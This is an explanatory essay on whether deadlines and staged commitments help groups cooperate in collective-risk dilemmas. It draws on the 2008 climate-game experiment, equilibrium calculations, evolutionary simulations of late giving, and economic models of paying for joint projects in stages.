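# Do deadlines and staged commitments change cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas?

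## The collective-risk game, and what deadlines and stages add

A collective-risk dilemma is a game in which a group faces a shared danger. Each member starts with some money, and the group can avert a loss only if total contributions reach a target before a deadline. If the group falls short, every member risks losing whatever they have kept. Researchers have used the game mostly as a model of climate policy, but it also fits smaller emergencies. *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2013) mentions neighbours who build a sandbag levee against a flood.

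Such efforts usually take place over time. Some agreements set a single deadline and leave open how the group will meet it. Others are staged commitments, which divide the work into steps, each due on its own date or when its own condition is met. The question is whether the timetable changes the group's chance of success.

Extra time could help or hurt cooperation, because it lets members build trust but also lets them wait for others to pay. The economist Thomas Schelling made the case for trust in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in a passage that Hilbe and colleagues quote. Two parties are each willing to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, but they can't reach an agreement because each fears that the other will cheat if it pays first. If they split the sum into many small payments, "each can try the other's good faith for a small price". But small payments also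 let members hold back while others pay, and if enough members do so, the account will be nearly empty when the last round begins. A deadline may make this worse, because members know how long they can wait. It may also help, because members close to the end can no longer hope that somebody else will make up the difference later.

### The experiment of 2008

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, ran the game in the laboratory with students. They formed groups of six and gave each member €40. Everyone knew the game would last ten rounds. In each round, all six members decided at the same time whether to put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, then saw what each member had given. The target was €120, half of the group's €240, so a member's fair share (the target divided equally) was €20,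 or €2 a round.

If a group reached the target, its members kept whatever money they had not contributed. If it missed the target, they all lost these savings with a fixed probability (the risk), which the experimenters set at 90%, 50% or 10%. The money in the common account was to pay for a newspaper advertisement about the climate, so contributions had some use beyond the game.

Five of ten groups reached the target at 90% risk, one of ten at 50%, and none at 10%. Groups at high risk also gave late. Hilbe and colleagues report that contributions shifted significantly towards the second half of the game. Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2018), in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, add that contributions stayed below the fair pace until near the end, and that the successful groups reached the target by giving more in the last rounds.

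Vicens and colleagues repeated the 90% version, with the same endowments, cap and target, among visitors to a fair in Barcelona. All 24 groups with equal endowments succeeded. Their total contributions ran ahead of €12 a round from the start, and members stopped giving once they had secured the target. *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* reports a third experiment, in which more than 65% of 12 groups succeeded under a known ten-round deadline, giving close to 12 units a round on average.

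So a known deadline does not by itself produce late giving. The Barcelona participants were aged 11 to 73 and not all students, they could see each member's running total, and their money went to planting trees. Any of these differences may have mattered, and the comparison does not show which did. Milinski and colleagues varied the risk across their three 2008 treatments, but all three had ten rounds and the same known end, so the results do not show how people would have behaved under a different timetable.

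### What members earn, and where they can get stuck

A member who contributes *x* euros in total keeps 40 − *x* if the group reaches €120. If the group falls short, the member keeps that amount only with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the risk, so the expected payoff is (1 − *p*)(40 − *x*). The table shows the expected payoff for three outcomes. In the near miss, five members give €20 and one gives €18, and the figure shown is for a member who gave €20.

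| Risk | All give their fair share | Nobody gives | Group misses by €2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | €2 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | €10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | €18 |

At 90% risk, a group can expect to earn five times as much by reaching the target as by giving nothing. At 50% the expected earnings are equal, and at 10% the group earns less on average by reaching the target. The low success rates in the two lower-risk treatments are therefore poor evidence of a failure to cooperate, because those groups had no financial reason to succeed. It is harder to explain why members at 10% risk gave as much as they did. Hilbe and colleagues suggest loss aversion, or a framing that made members feel they should reach the target.

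The last column shows why partial cooperation is so costly. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, call narrowly missing the target the worst possible outcome, because members have contributed to protection they do not get.

Half the groups failed at 90% risk, even though success pays so well there, partly because failure can also be stable. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Everyone giving nothing is a Nash equilibrium here. One member can contribute at most €40, a third of the target, so a lone contributor cannot save the group and only keeps less. At 90% risk, giving €2 lowers that member's expected payoff from €4 to €3.80.

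"Everyone gives €20" also meets the test at 90% risk. A member who gives €2 more keeps €18 instead of €20, and one who gives €2 less causes the group to fail and can expect to keep only €2.20. A member who gives less does best by giving nothing, but the expected payoff is still only €4.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which had language models play this same game, gives the general rule. Suppose the group hits €120 exactly. A member who gave *x* keeps 40 − *x*, and would expect 40(1 − *p*) by giving nothing, where *p* is the risk. The member therefore has no reason to give less as long as *x* ≤ 40*p*, which is €36 at 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 10%. Six members can raise at most 240*p* this way, so an equilibrium that reaches €120 needs a risk of at least 50%. No other total above zero is stable. If the group overshoots, someone can give €2 less and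 still be safe. If it falls short, every contributor would have done better to keep the money.

This rule doesn't require equal shares. At 90% risk, four members could give €30 each and two could give nothing. Each of the four would keep €10, more than the €4 they could expect if they gave nothing, and the other two would keep all €40. Abou Chakra and Traulsen describe a more extreme case in which half the members give the maximum in every round and the other half give nothing. In the game with €40 endowments, that arrangement holds only when the loss is certain, because at 90% risk a member who gives all €40 keeps nothing, but could expect €4 by not contributing.

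The members thus have to agree on whether to reach the target and who pays for it, and their interests conflict directly on who pays. Huynh and colleagues show that, unless the loss is certain, whoever contributes less within a group earns more, whether or not the group succeeds. In a successful group, a member who gave €10 less than another ends up with €10 more.

In the ten-round game, a member's payoff depends on the total given and not on when it was given, so every sequence of contributions that adds up to €20 is worth the same. Abou Chakra and Traulsen count 19 ways to give a fair share over four rounds and 8,953 over ten. Huynh and colleagues prove that the ten-round game has the same equilibrium totals as the one-round game, but they make no claim about subgame perfection, a stricter standard under which each player's plan must remain a best reply from every point in the game onward.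 The equilibrium analysis identifies the totals a group could settle on, but not which one it will reach or how.

### Why the starting mix matters

Evolutionary game theory is one way to approach that problem. It models a large population instead of a single careful reasoner. Each individual follows some rule of play, and rules that earn more gain followers. "Evolution" here can mean cultural change in beliefs and norms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains. In the standard equation, the replicator equation, the share *s* of cooperators changes at the rate *s*(1 − *s*) times cooperators' earnings minus defectors' earnings, so the share rises when cooperators earn more and falls when they earn less. Because earnings depend on whom one meets, the initial share of cooperators can determine where the population ends up.

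In a simplified game from Hilbe and colleagues, two players meet for a single round, and the target equals one player's endowment. A fair sharer gives half of their endowment, and a defector gives nothing. A defector always misses the target, and so expects to keep a fraction 1 − *p* of the endowment. A fair sharer keeps half when paired with another fair sharer, and expects to keep (1 − *p*)/2 when paired with a defector. Fair sharers therefore earn more than defectors only when their share of the population exceeds (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is one ninth at 90% risk and two thirds at 60%. For the same game and risk, fair sharing spreads to everyone if its initial share is above this threshold and dies out if it is below.

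The same problem is harder in larger groups. In a one-round form of the 2008 game where members give either €20 or nothing, a fair sharer succeeds only if all five others are fair sharers too, which happens with probability *s*⁵. Fair sharing then earns more than giving nothing only if *s*⁵ > (1 − *p*)/*p*. At 90% risk, fair sharers must make up more than about 64% of the population, compared with 11% in the two-player game.

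The barrier is lower when the group can succeed without a contribution from every member. Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape*, studied groups in which only a minimum number must contribute. A member's contribution then changes the outcome only if the group is exactly one contributor short. Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2023), in *Coevolutionary dynamics via adaptive feedback in collective-risk social dilemma game*, give the resulting advantage of cooperators over defectors. For a group of six that needs three contributors, each paying a tenth of their endowment, the advantage as a fraction of the endowment is 10*s*²(1 − *s*)³*p* − 0.1.

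When the loss is certain, this expression is positive if cooperators make up between about 12% and 74% of the population. A population that starts below 12% loses its cooperators, while one that starts above it settles near 74%, with the remaining defectors benefiting from contributions that the group would have had anyway. At 50% risk, the starting threshold rises to about 20% and the share of cooperators settles at about 63%. Santos and Pacheco also find that chance and copying errors can carry a small population over the threshold.

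These calculations allow each player only one decision. With several rounds, players can respond to what others have done, which makes new strategies possible. The most important is conditional cooperation, in which a player contributes only if others have contributed. Whether these players contribute depends on what they see in the early rounds.

### Delay, defection and the point of no return

What they see can mislead them, because whether a player has defected depends on the total contributed, not on when it was contributed. For example, a group in the 2008 game might include Anna, Ben and Clara. Anna gives nothing for five rounds and then €4 in each of the last five. Ben gives nothing throughout. Clara gives €4 in each of the first three rounds and then stops. Anna has delayed, but she has contributed her full fair share of €20. Ben and Clara have both defected, because Ben's total is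 zero and Clara's is only €12.

After round 5, however, Anna and Ben have identical records, and Clara looks the most cooperative of the three. A conditional cooperator who reads Anna's delay as defection may stop contributing, and the group can then fail even though Anna meant to contribute. Timing can therefore affect the outcome even though the payoffs don't depend on it directly.

Late giving also does not show why a member waited. Hilbe and colleagues note that a member may wait to exploit the others or out of fear that an early contribution will be wasted. The payoffs give some reason to doubt that fear explains much at high risk. If the group fails anyway, a member who gave €20 has €20 at stake in the lottery instead of €40. At 90% risk, this lowers the expected payoff from €4 to €2, because the money would probably have been lost anyway. A member who keeps €20 while the others cover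 the gap gains the full €20. But people do not always weigh expected values, and a member who is lucky in the lottery ends up €20 poorer for having contributed. A member may also wait while fully intending to contribute later. In the simulations of Abou Chakra and Traulsen, the winning strategies wait and then contribute.

The cap on contributions limits how long a group can wait. Six members who may each give up to €4 a round can raise at most €24 in a round, or €120 in five rounds. A group with nothing in its account after round 5 can therefore still reach the target if every member gives the maximum in every remaining round. After that, the minimum total needed to keep the target within reach rises by €24 a round.

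| After round | Total at an even pace | Lowest total that keeps the target reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | €60 | €0 |
| 6 | €72 | €24 |
| 7 | €84 | €48 |
| 8 | €96 | €72 |
| 9 | €108 | €96 |
| 10 | €120 | €120 |

A group on the lower path has €72 after round 8, so all six members must give €4 in both remaining rounds. If one member gives only €2 even once, the group misses the target. A group with €96 at that point needs only €24 more and could succeed even if three members stopped giving, provided the other three gave the maximum. So although delay costs a member nothing directly, it reduces the group's ability to make up for a defector or a mistake.

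Huynh and colleagues call a group's failure "settled" once the group falls below the figure in the right-hand column. No further contribution can then change the outcome, and each one only lowers the contributor's expected payoff. The same limit applies to individuals. A member who has given nothing by the end of round 6 can contribute at most €16, so what looked like delay after round 5 is now defection, whatever the member intended.

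The floors in the table follow from the cap and are not rules of the game. Nobody announces them, so a group can pass one without noticing. An intermediate target, by contrast, is a part of the full target that the rules make due before the deadline, for instance €60 by the end of round 5. A group that misses it may still be able to reach €120 by the round 10 deadline. Vicens and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups met an intermediate target more often than the final one.

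Adding rounds is a separate change from adding an intermediate target. A game can have ten rounds and no intermediate target, as in the 2008 game, or two rounds with a sum due after the first. According to Hilbe and colleagues, rounds give players information about each other's choices, so ten decisions made without that information would amount to a one-round game, even if they were months apart.

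The effect of an intermediate target depends largely on whether missing it carries a penalty. Without one, the target leaves all payoffs and equilibrium totals unchanged. It can still help by giving members a shared idea of how much to expect from one another by round 5, and by giving conditional cooperators a standard for judging a slow start. If missing the target brings a separate loss, the payoffs change. Anna's plan to pay nothing until round 6 could then cost her and the rest of the group money at the halfway point, even if she later pays her full fair share.

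## The case that acting in steps makes cooperation possible

Supporters of staged commitments can also argue that they work without a penalty for missing a step. On Schelling's account, dividing a payment is enough to reduce the risk of going first. Suppose his two parties split their million dollars into ten payments of $100,000. Whoever pays first risks $100,000 instead of the full million, and can stop if the other party doesn't match it. A party that fails to match the first payment saves $100,000 but loses the nine payments that the other would still have made.

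Instalments also give each party some leverage. Nobody can take money back from the Red Cross, so a party can punish the other only by withholding later payments. A party that has paid the whole million at once has nothing left to withhold. Schelling adds that an early exchange, however small, lets each party see that the other understands what trust is worth. He suspects that lenders have a similar reason for asking for frequent repayments instead of one lump sum.

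The weak point in Schelling's scheme is the last payment. After nine payments each, neither party loses anything by skipping the tenth, because no later payment depends on it. If each expects the other to skip the tenth, skipping the ninth has no consequences either, and so on back to the first. This reasoning, which works out the best choice in the last round and then in each earlier round in turn, is called backward induction. The scheme therefore needs something besides the payments, such as a reputation that will matter later.

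In a collective-risk dilemma, the target gives members a reason to make the last payment, because that payment can decide whether the group succeeds. In the 2008 game, a member who has given €2 in each of nine rounds has €22 left. If the other five are also on pace and give their last €2, paying leaves this member with €20. Not paying leaves an expected €22(1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk of losing the remaining money if the group misses the target, so paying is better if *p* is above one eleventh. In general, a member who expects the others to finish does better on average by finishing too if the amount still owed is less than *p* times the money the member has left.

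| Given so far | Still in hand | Still owed | Finishing pays if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €40 | €20 | 50% |
| €10 | €30 | €10 | 33% |
| €16 | €24 | €4 | 17% |
| €18 | €22 | €2 | 9% |

Members can't recover money they have already given, so each step makes the rest of the effort easier to justify. This explains how a group close to its target can keep contributing, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to start. At 10% risk, a member does slightly better by paying the last €2, but would have done much better if nobody had contributed at all.

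### One round between two players

Hilbe and colleagues use a simplified two-player game, in which the target equals one player's endowment, to address the problem of getting cooperation started. If the endowment is 1, a fair share is 1/2. With a single round, fair sharing is an equilibrium when the risk *p* is at least 50%, because a fair sharer keeps 1/2 and a defector can expect 1 − *p*.

Fair sharing spreads only if fair sharers initially make up more than (1 − *p*)/*p* of the population, where *p* is the risk. Defectors must therefore start at less than 2 − 1/*p* of the population, which is two thirds at 75% risk and eight ninths at 90%.

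The model has a third type, the altruist, who gives the whole endowment. Altruists always end up with nothing, so they die out, but until then they help defectors. An altruist meets the target alone, so a defector paired with one keeps 1, while a fair sharer keeps only 1/2. This may be why defection takes over more often in the simulations than the formula predicts. When Hilbe and colleagues drew 20,000 random starting mixes of the three types, roughly a quarter of the populations at 90% risk ended in universal defection. If the mixes had contained only fair sharers and defectors, with every proportion equally likely, one in nine would have ended that way.

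### What a second round adds

In the two-round version, each player can give 0 or 1/2 in each round, and the target is still 1. A plan specifies what a player gives in the first round and how they respond in the second to each of the partner's two possible first moves, so there are eight plans.

| First round | If the partner gave | If the partner gave nothing | Type of player |
|---|---|---|---|
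| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Defector |
| Nothing | Gives | Nothing | Conditional cooperator |
| Nothing | Nothing | Gives | Wait-and-see player |
| Nothing | Gives | Gives | Late fair sharer |
| Gives | Nothing | Nothing | Early fair sharer |
| Gives | Gives | Nothing | Gives again only to match |
| Gives | Nothing | Gives | Gives again only to fill a gap |
| Gives | Gives | Gives | Altruist |

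The case for steps depends on how three of these types do against each other. The next table shows how much the player named on the left can expect to keep at 75% risk.

| | Against a defector | Against a conditional cooperator | Against an early fair sharer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Conditional cooperator | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Early fair sharer | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

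Among defectors, a conditional cooperator never sees a contribution and so never makes one. It earns 0.25, the same as a defector, so selection doesn't remove it and the type can become common by chance. Once conditional cooperators pass one third of the population, an early fair sharer who appears earns more than a defector, because enough partners respond to the first contribution by contributing too. Conditional cooperators also gain from these meetings, and both types become more common as defectors decline.

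Early fair sharers eventually do best. Two conditional cooperators each wait for the other to start, so they miss the target. An early fair sharer reaches it with either a conditional cooperator or another early fair sharer. When everyone is an early fair sharer, a lone defector earns 0.25 while the rest earn 0.50, so defection cannot spread again.

One-round fair sharers need to reach the same one-third threshold, but selection pushes them out while they are rare because they earn only 0.125 among defectors, half of what everyone else earns. Conditional cooperators have better odds. If chance alone decides which type gets copied, a single conditional cooperator in a population of 100 has about a 1 in 34 chance of reaching 34 copies before dying out. At 90% risk, it needs only 12 copies, and the chance rises to about 1 in 12.

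The two-player simulations of Hilbe and colleagues start from random mixes that already contain all eight types, so they do not rely on this kind of luck. At 80% risk, more than 95% of the populations learned to reach the target with two rounds, compared with 63% with one. The lowest average payoff across all levels of risk was more than 17% higher with two rounds. When the risk was between 50% and about 67%, most players were early fair sharers, who profited from the conditional cooperators. At higher risks, players tended to contribute in the second round instead.

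The difference between 63% and 95% probably overstates the value of seeing what a partner has done. A two-round game in which players couldn't see each other's moves would have four plans, two of which are fair sharing, one early and one late. A random mix would then contain one half fair sharers on average instead of one third, and one quarter defectors instead of one third. More populations would start above the threshold, even without any information about partners.

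Two entries in the published payoff matrix also conflict with the rules. In one, a conditional cooperator keeps the full endowment against an altruist, although the conditional cooperator gives half of it in the second round. In the other, a wait-and-see player and a late fair sharer miss the target, although each gives half. If the simulations used these values, the percentages could be somewhat off. The direction is hard to guess because the first error favours a type that helps cooperation and the second penalises one.

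A more basic limitation is that the two-round game has no small steps. A single payment of 1/2 is a full fair share, so whoever pays first risks as much as someone who pays a fair share in the one-round game. The model therefore supports only the part of Schelling's argument about responding to the other side. Testing the part about small payments requires a game with more rounds, in which players can split a fair share into smaller payments.

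### Larger groups and more rounds

In their larger simulations, Hilbe and colleagues set the target at half of the group's combined endowment and let each member give a fixed fraction of their own endowment per round. With twelve rounds, a fair share takes six contributions. Members respond to the group's running total, not to what particular members have done. A member's plan sets a threshold for the total in each round and specifies whether to give if the total has reached it and whether to give if it has not.

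A population of 100 plays 1,000 of these games in each generation, and 3% of the plans passed on to the next generation change at random. The reported results are averaged over 100,000 generations. Because the random changes keep introducing new plans, the outcome depends much less on the starting mix of plans than it does in the two-player simulations.

Larger groups found cooperation much harder. In games of six rounds at 80% risk, pairs almost always reached the target and kept about half of their endowment, the most they could hope for. Groups of twelve typically failed and kept about a fifth. In the one-round game in which members give a fair share or nothing, also at 80% risk, fair sharing spreads only if it starts above 25% of the population in pairs, 76% in groups of six and 88% in groups of twelve.

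Six-member groups succeeded more often with extra rounds whenever the risk was above 50%, and the extra rounds helped most at intermediate risks such as 80%. That makes sense because below 50% a member has no financial reason to give a fair share, and when the loss is almost certain, groups already have a strong reason to succeed without extra rounds.

Hilbe and colleagues also conclude that time is especially important in larger groups, though their evidence for this is less direct. One set of simulations varies group size over six rounds, and the other varies the number of rounds for groups of six. Large groups clearly have more room to improve, but neither set shows how much a group of twelve gains from additional rounds.

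Some groups failed even with twelve rounds and a risk close to 100%. More rounds do not remove the equilibrium in which nobody gives. A member who responds to the running total also cannot single out a defector, because withholding a contribution hurts everyone in the group equally.

In the simulations, members gave little in the early rounds, yet adding those rounds made success more likely. Hilbe and colleagues explain that early contributions draw in conditional cooperators and so help a population move away from defection. Once most players cooperate, those who give late do better because others find it harder to exploit them, and early giving declines. So the early rounds may have helped even successful groups whose members gave little in them.

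But this process runs over many generations of players, whereas the students in the 2008 experiment played once. A group that faces a single danger is in the same position, and its members can build trust only from what they see within that one game. The model shows how a society with long experience of such problems could learn to solve them, but it is less informative about a group facing one for the first time.

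### How soon members must respond

Time also helps in the volunteer's dilemma, a simpler problem in which one person's effort is enough for the whole group. Hilbe and colleagues cite 1993 work by Weesie, which found that adding time made each person more likely to volunteer. When the costs of volunteering differed, the person with the lowest cost volunteered immediately. The group in that game only has to settle who will act, whereas in a collective-risk dilemma several members have to act, and one may hold back until it is too late for the others to respond.

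*Evolution of conditional cooperation in collective-risk social dilemma with repeated group interactions* (Hua, Hui and Liu, 2023) examines how late a response can come. In its model, groups of six need three contributors. They play the whole game five times on average and can suffer the loss each time. Some players, called conditional cooperators, give nothing at first and pay a small cost to observe the group. From a set round onward, they contribute if too few others have done so and the risk is at or above the level they tolerate. Because they step in when others have not given enough, they are closer to the wait-and-see players of the two-round game.

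In one set of calculations, the risk was 30% and these players tolerated a risk of up to 20%. Cooperation stayed high if they switched in an intermediate round. If they waited until the fifth round, the result depended on the starting mix, and in some cases they displaced the players who had contributed from the start. When Hua and colleagues added players who never contribute, all three types could coexist from most starting mixes if the switch came as early as the second round, but this outcome became rarer with later switching.

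Late responses do so much damage partly because the group can suffer a loss in every round. A player who switches in the fifth round has already left the group exposed four times. In the 2008 game, no loss can occur until the deadline, so a late response does no harm as long as the group can still catch up. The result therefore applies best to staged commitments in which each missed stage causes its own harm.

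### Paying for a joint project in stages

Economists have studied the closely related question of whether partners will finish a joint project if they pay for it bit by bit and cannot commit in advance. *Joint Projects without Commitment* (Admati and Perry, 1991) models partners who take turns contributing until the project is complete and cannot recover their payments. The game has only one subgame-perfect path of play, and on that path the partners may leave a project unfinished even though it would be worth more to them than it costs.

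Payments that nobody can recover can discourage people from paying first. Suppose two neighbours want a wall that costs 12 and would be worth 8 to each. The first neighbour pays 6 and hopes the second will pay the rest. Since that 6 is gone either way, it would still be worth it for the first neighbour to pay another 6 to get a wall worth 8. The second neighbour can see this and may decide to wait. If the first neighbour then pays the rest, that neighbour will have spent 12 for a benefit of 8. A neighbour who foresees this may never make the first payment.

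The same reasoning kept the group cooperating in the 2008 game, but here it works against the person who gives early. Having already paid makes it worthwhile for that person to finish, so their partner can infer that they will probably do so alone. The caps on giving in the 2008 game limit this danger, because an early giver cannot make up for everyone else.

Admati and Perry contrast their result with a "subscription game", in which partners commit money but pay only if the commitments cover the full cost, and the outcome is efficient. A partner who subscribes first loses nothing if the other refuses, so the partners don't need to test each other's good faith with small sums. This suggests that making payment conditional on full funding deals with the fear of going first more reliably than instalments do.

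Marx and Matthews (2000), in *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*, model players who can give any amount in any period up to a final date and who see only the group's total. They find that the players can all but complete the project if there are enough periods, the players value the project similarly, and they are patient or the periods are short. This holds even under perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a demanding standard that requires each player's plan to make sense at every stage, given what that player can reasonably believe about the others' contributions. In some of these equilibria, the time to completion shrinks towards zero as the periods get shorter, so a project with many steps need not take long.

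In Admati and Perry's model, partners must take turns, so each can leave the next move to the other, and they benefit only once the project is complete. Marx and Matthews let all players contribute in the same period and consider projects that yield a flow of benefits, so players can start to benefit earlier.

Admati and Perry find a single path and show that it can be inefficient. Marx and Matthews show that good equilibria exist, but not that players are likely to find one. Their result therefore shows only that acting in steps can make cooperation possible.

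The 2008 game has features of both models. Several favour the optimistic result, since all six members act in every round, they gain equally from success, and delay carries no direct penalty. But contributions cannot be recovered, and a partly filled account protects nobody, whereas half of a flood-control scheme might still protect some houses.

In a study listed in Millersville University's *Dissemination of Student Publications*, Ronald Baker (2018) examined two ways of making a staged project more attractive, both in theory and in the laboratory. One raised the benefit of each further contribution as the group passed certain thresholds. The other added a benefit that the group received only if it completed the project. The completion benefit did more to get projects finished than rising benefits alone.

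The collective-risk dilemma has a large completion benefit. At 90% risk, reaching the target raises the chance of keeping one's savings from 10% to 100%, which gives members a strong reason to take the last step. They would lack that reason in a staged commitment whose final step brought little extra benefit, even if every earlier stage had been worth more than the one before.

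## The case that a known deadline leads members to wait

A member who knows when the game ends can spend the early rounds waiting, even while intending to pay, though supporters of staged commitments see those rounds as a chance to build trust. The member reasons backwards from the deadline, as with Schelling's ten payments, where this removed the reason to pay at all. In a collective-risk dilemma, it removes only the reason to pay early.

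### Working back from the last round

Suppose the account in the 2008 game holds €96 before round 10, €16 from each of the six members. The group needs another €24, so all six must give the maximum of €4. If the group misses the target, each member has a 90% risk of losing whatever money they have left. A member who gives €4 keeps €20 if the others do the same, but one who holds back makes the group miss the target and can expect to keep at most €2.40. Each member therefore does best by giving €4 if they expect the others to do so.

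The same comparison leads everyone to pay in rounds 9, 8, 7 and 6, and on this path the account is still empty at the start of round 6. Members who expect one another to pay in all the remaining rounds can therefore give nothing through round 5 and still reach €120. Once they know this, they have little reason to give sooner. A member who pays €2 in round 3 reduces what the group needs later, but another member may be the one who then pays less.

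Hilbe and colleagues reach the same schedule, in which players who intend to meet the target give nothing in the first half of the game and the maximum in the second. They describe late giving as a form of self-commitment. With a cap of €4 a round, a member who has given nothing after round 5 can give at most €20, which is exactly a fair share. Waiting therefore proves that this member will not cover for anyone else.

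Members who give at an even pace have no such protection. Suppose Ben gives nothing while the other five give €2 a round. After round 5 the account holds €50, and each of the five has €30 left. They can still raise the missing €70 by giving €14 more each, which would leave each with €16, compared with an expected €3 if they gave up. It is in their interest to pay Ben's share, and Ben, who would keep all €40, can see that. He can give nothing through round 8, and the five could still pay his share in the rounds that remain.

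If the other five also give nothing until round 6, they can raise only €100 between them in the remaining rounds. The group then fails unless Ben contributes, and his expected earnings from refusing fall from €40 to €4.

However, waiting shows only that a member can't give more than €20, not that they will give anything. The backward reasoning also assumes that the others will finish. If everyone expects an empty account to stay empty, keeping the money is also the best choice in round 6. Backward induction can therefore show when a group that is going to succeed should pay, but not whether a group will succeed.

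### Waiting in simulated populations

Abou Chakra and Traulsen tested whether waiting would emerge among simulated players who don't reason backwards. Each player decides what to give by comparing the running total with a threshold, the same kind of rule that Hilbe and colleagues later used. A player might give €4 once the account holds €30 and nothing before that, which rewards a good start. Another might give only while the account is below the threshold, which makes up for what others haven't paid.

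The population started with random rules, and average contributions and earnings settled within about 200 generations. At 10% risk, contributions dropped to zero. At 90% risk, players contributed about half their endowment on average, and groups reached the target in more than 80% of games.

At high risk, the dominant pattern was to give nothing in the first half of the game and the maximum in every remaining round. Abou Chakra and Traulsen call it "fair rational" because the player gives a fair share but times it according to backward induction. They also started populations in which everyone behaved alike and measured how long that behaviour stayed in the majority. They compared the late pattern with giving nothing, giving everything, giving evenly, and giving the maximum early and then stopping. Once the risk was high enough, the late pattern lasted longest.

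Giving evenly loses to giving late, even though it earns the same €20 when everyone does it. Abou Chakra and Traulsen explain that early contributions let other strategies invade. One likely route starts with players who give €2 a round but would give more if the account fell behind. While everyone is on pace, they behave exactly like players who always give €2, so they can become common by chance. A player who gives nothing can then rely on them to cover the shortfall. Under the late pattern, nobody can give more to make up a shortfall, so a player who gives less causes their own group to miss the target.

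Waiting also makes it clearer what each member has to do. Of the 8,953 ways to give a fair share over ten rounds, 2,907 remain after one round of giving nothing, 161 after three rounds and only one after five.

Players still contributed late under most of the changes that Abou Chakra and Traulsen made to the game. Larger groups contributed only when the risk was higher, because each member was less likely to determine whether the group succeeded, but they still gave mainly in the second half. When the risk was high enough, players also gave late in a version where each contribution lowered the risk a little, instead of all the risk being removed at the target.

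Players started giving later when the cap on contributions was higher. With a cap of €2 a round, they contributed in all ten rounds, because a fair share takes that long to pay. With a cap of €10, they began in round 9. A low cap can therefore lead people to give early even if they would all prefer to wait. It also makes overestimating the cap dangerous. Members who believed they could give €5 a round might wait until round 7, but if the true limit was €4, they could then raise only €96. Abou Chakra and Traulsen therefore stress that members need to know the maximum, or they may be too optimistic about catching up.

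An uncertain target reduced success more. In one comparison at the same risk, groups reached a known target 95% of the time, a target that varied randomly around its expected value 80% of the time, and a more variable target 50% of the time. When the target was uncertain, more players gave too much or nothing, and fewer gave exactly a fair share. A group that raises exactly the expected sum fails whenever the target turns out to be higher, and members who have waited as long as the cap allows can't give extra as a safety margin.

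### Whether delay causes failure

Late money counts in full in these models, so delay alone need not cause failure, and the populations that gave late did have a high success rate. Hilbe and colleagues treat the equal value of early and late money as a limiting case that suits problems where the loss from waiting is small compared with what is at stake. The advice changes when losses can occur in any round, as in *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*.

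Waiting leaves a group exposed to mistakes. If nobody gives until round 6, the group succeeds only if members give the maximum in all 30 remaining decisions. If each decision has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the group succeeds about 74% of the time, and if the chance is 5%, about 21% of the time.

A group that gives evenly and makes up any shortfall in the next round is much safer. Only an error in round 10 can make it fail, so with a 1% chance of error it succeeds about 94% of the time. But a group that reliably makes up for mistakes will also make up for Ben's missing contributions. Members therefore have to choose between guarding against errors and guarding against free-riders, and those who wait to contribute are choosing to guard against free-riders.

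### What people did compared with the simulations

Hilbe and colleagues compared when players gave in their simulations with when they gave in the 2008 experiment at 90% risk, which had a similar set-up. The simulated players gave close to the maximum in the last round, but always gave something early on, however long the game lasted. Giving also rose towards the end of the experiment, but less steeply, so the simulated players procrastinated more than people did.

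Hilbe and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the students waited less than the simulated players. First, the simulated players respond only to the group's total, whereas the students could also react to the previous round or to what particular members had done. An early contribution may do more good when others can see who made it. Second, the students played only once, so they had no chance to learn the advantage of waiting. Third, the model leaves out psychological motives such as loss aversion.

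For the last two reasons, Hilbe and colleagues expect that people would wait more if they played repeatedly. Neither the 2008 experiment nor the one in Barcelona can test this, because participants in both played only once.

The comparison counts against blaming the 2008 failures on delay alone. The students delayed less than the simulated players, yet half of their groups failed at 90% risk, compared with fewer than a fifth of the groups in the 2012 simulations. The students lacked the simulated players' long history, so a student who saw little money in the account had to guess whether the others would pay at the end.

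Members who don't know when the game will end can't safely plan to contribute at the last moment. *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* reports more early contributions when the end was uncertain.

### When early giving has a different price

We have assumed so far that a contribution costs the same whenever a member makes it. In many real efforts, early action is more expensive or cheaper than late action, which can strengthen or overturn the case for waiting.

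Abou Chakra and Traulsen made early contributions more valuable by paying interest on the common account. Contributions then moved to the first half of the game in groups of every size they tried. None of their other changes had this effect. The interest had to be high enough for a small early payment to replace a larger late one. A single €2 contribution in round 1 grows to €4 by round 10 only if it earns about 8% a round.

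Interest also let groups reach the target while giving less than half of their endowment. But it made populations less stable, because other strategies could invade those that gave early. Interest changed the timing of contributions but did not remove the weakness that had made early giving unattractive.

Impatience works in the opposite direction. If the benefit arrives only at the deadline, a member who pays early bears the cost long before any return. Kölle and Lauer (2018), in *Cooperation, Discounting, and the Effects of Delayed Costs and Benefits*, measured the effect of such a gap. They put 248 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. They doubled all contributions and divided them equally among the four, so each token contributed returned half a token to the giver. They paid out the money from kept tokens and the money from the shared pool either after one day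 or after twelve months.

Students gave 9.6 tokens on average when the money they kept and the shared benefit were both paid after a day. When the shared benefit came a year later, they gave 4.6, or 52% less. When the benefit came at once and the kept money came a year later, they gave 16.4, or 71% more. When both came after a year, they gave 10.2, which was not significantly different from the first case. Giving therefore depended on the time between the two payments rather than on how far off both were.

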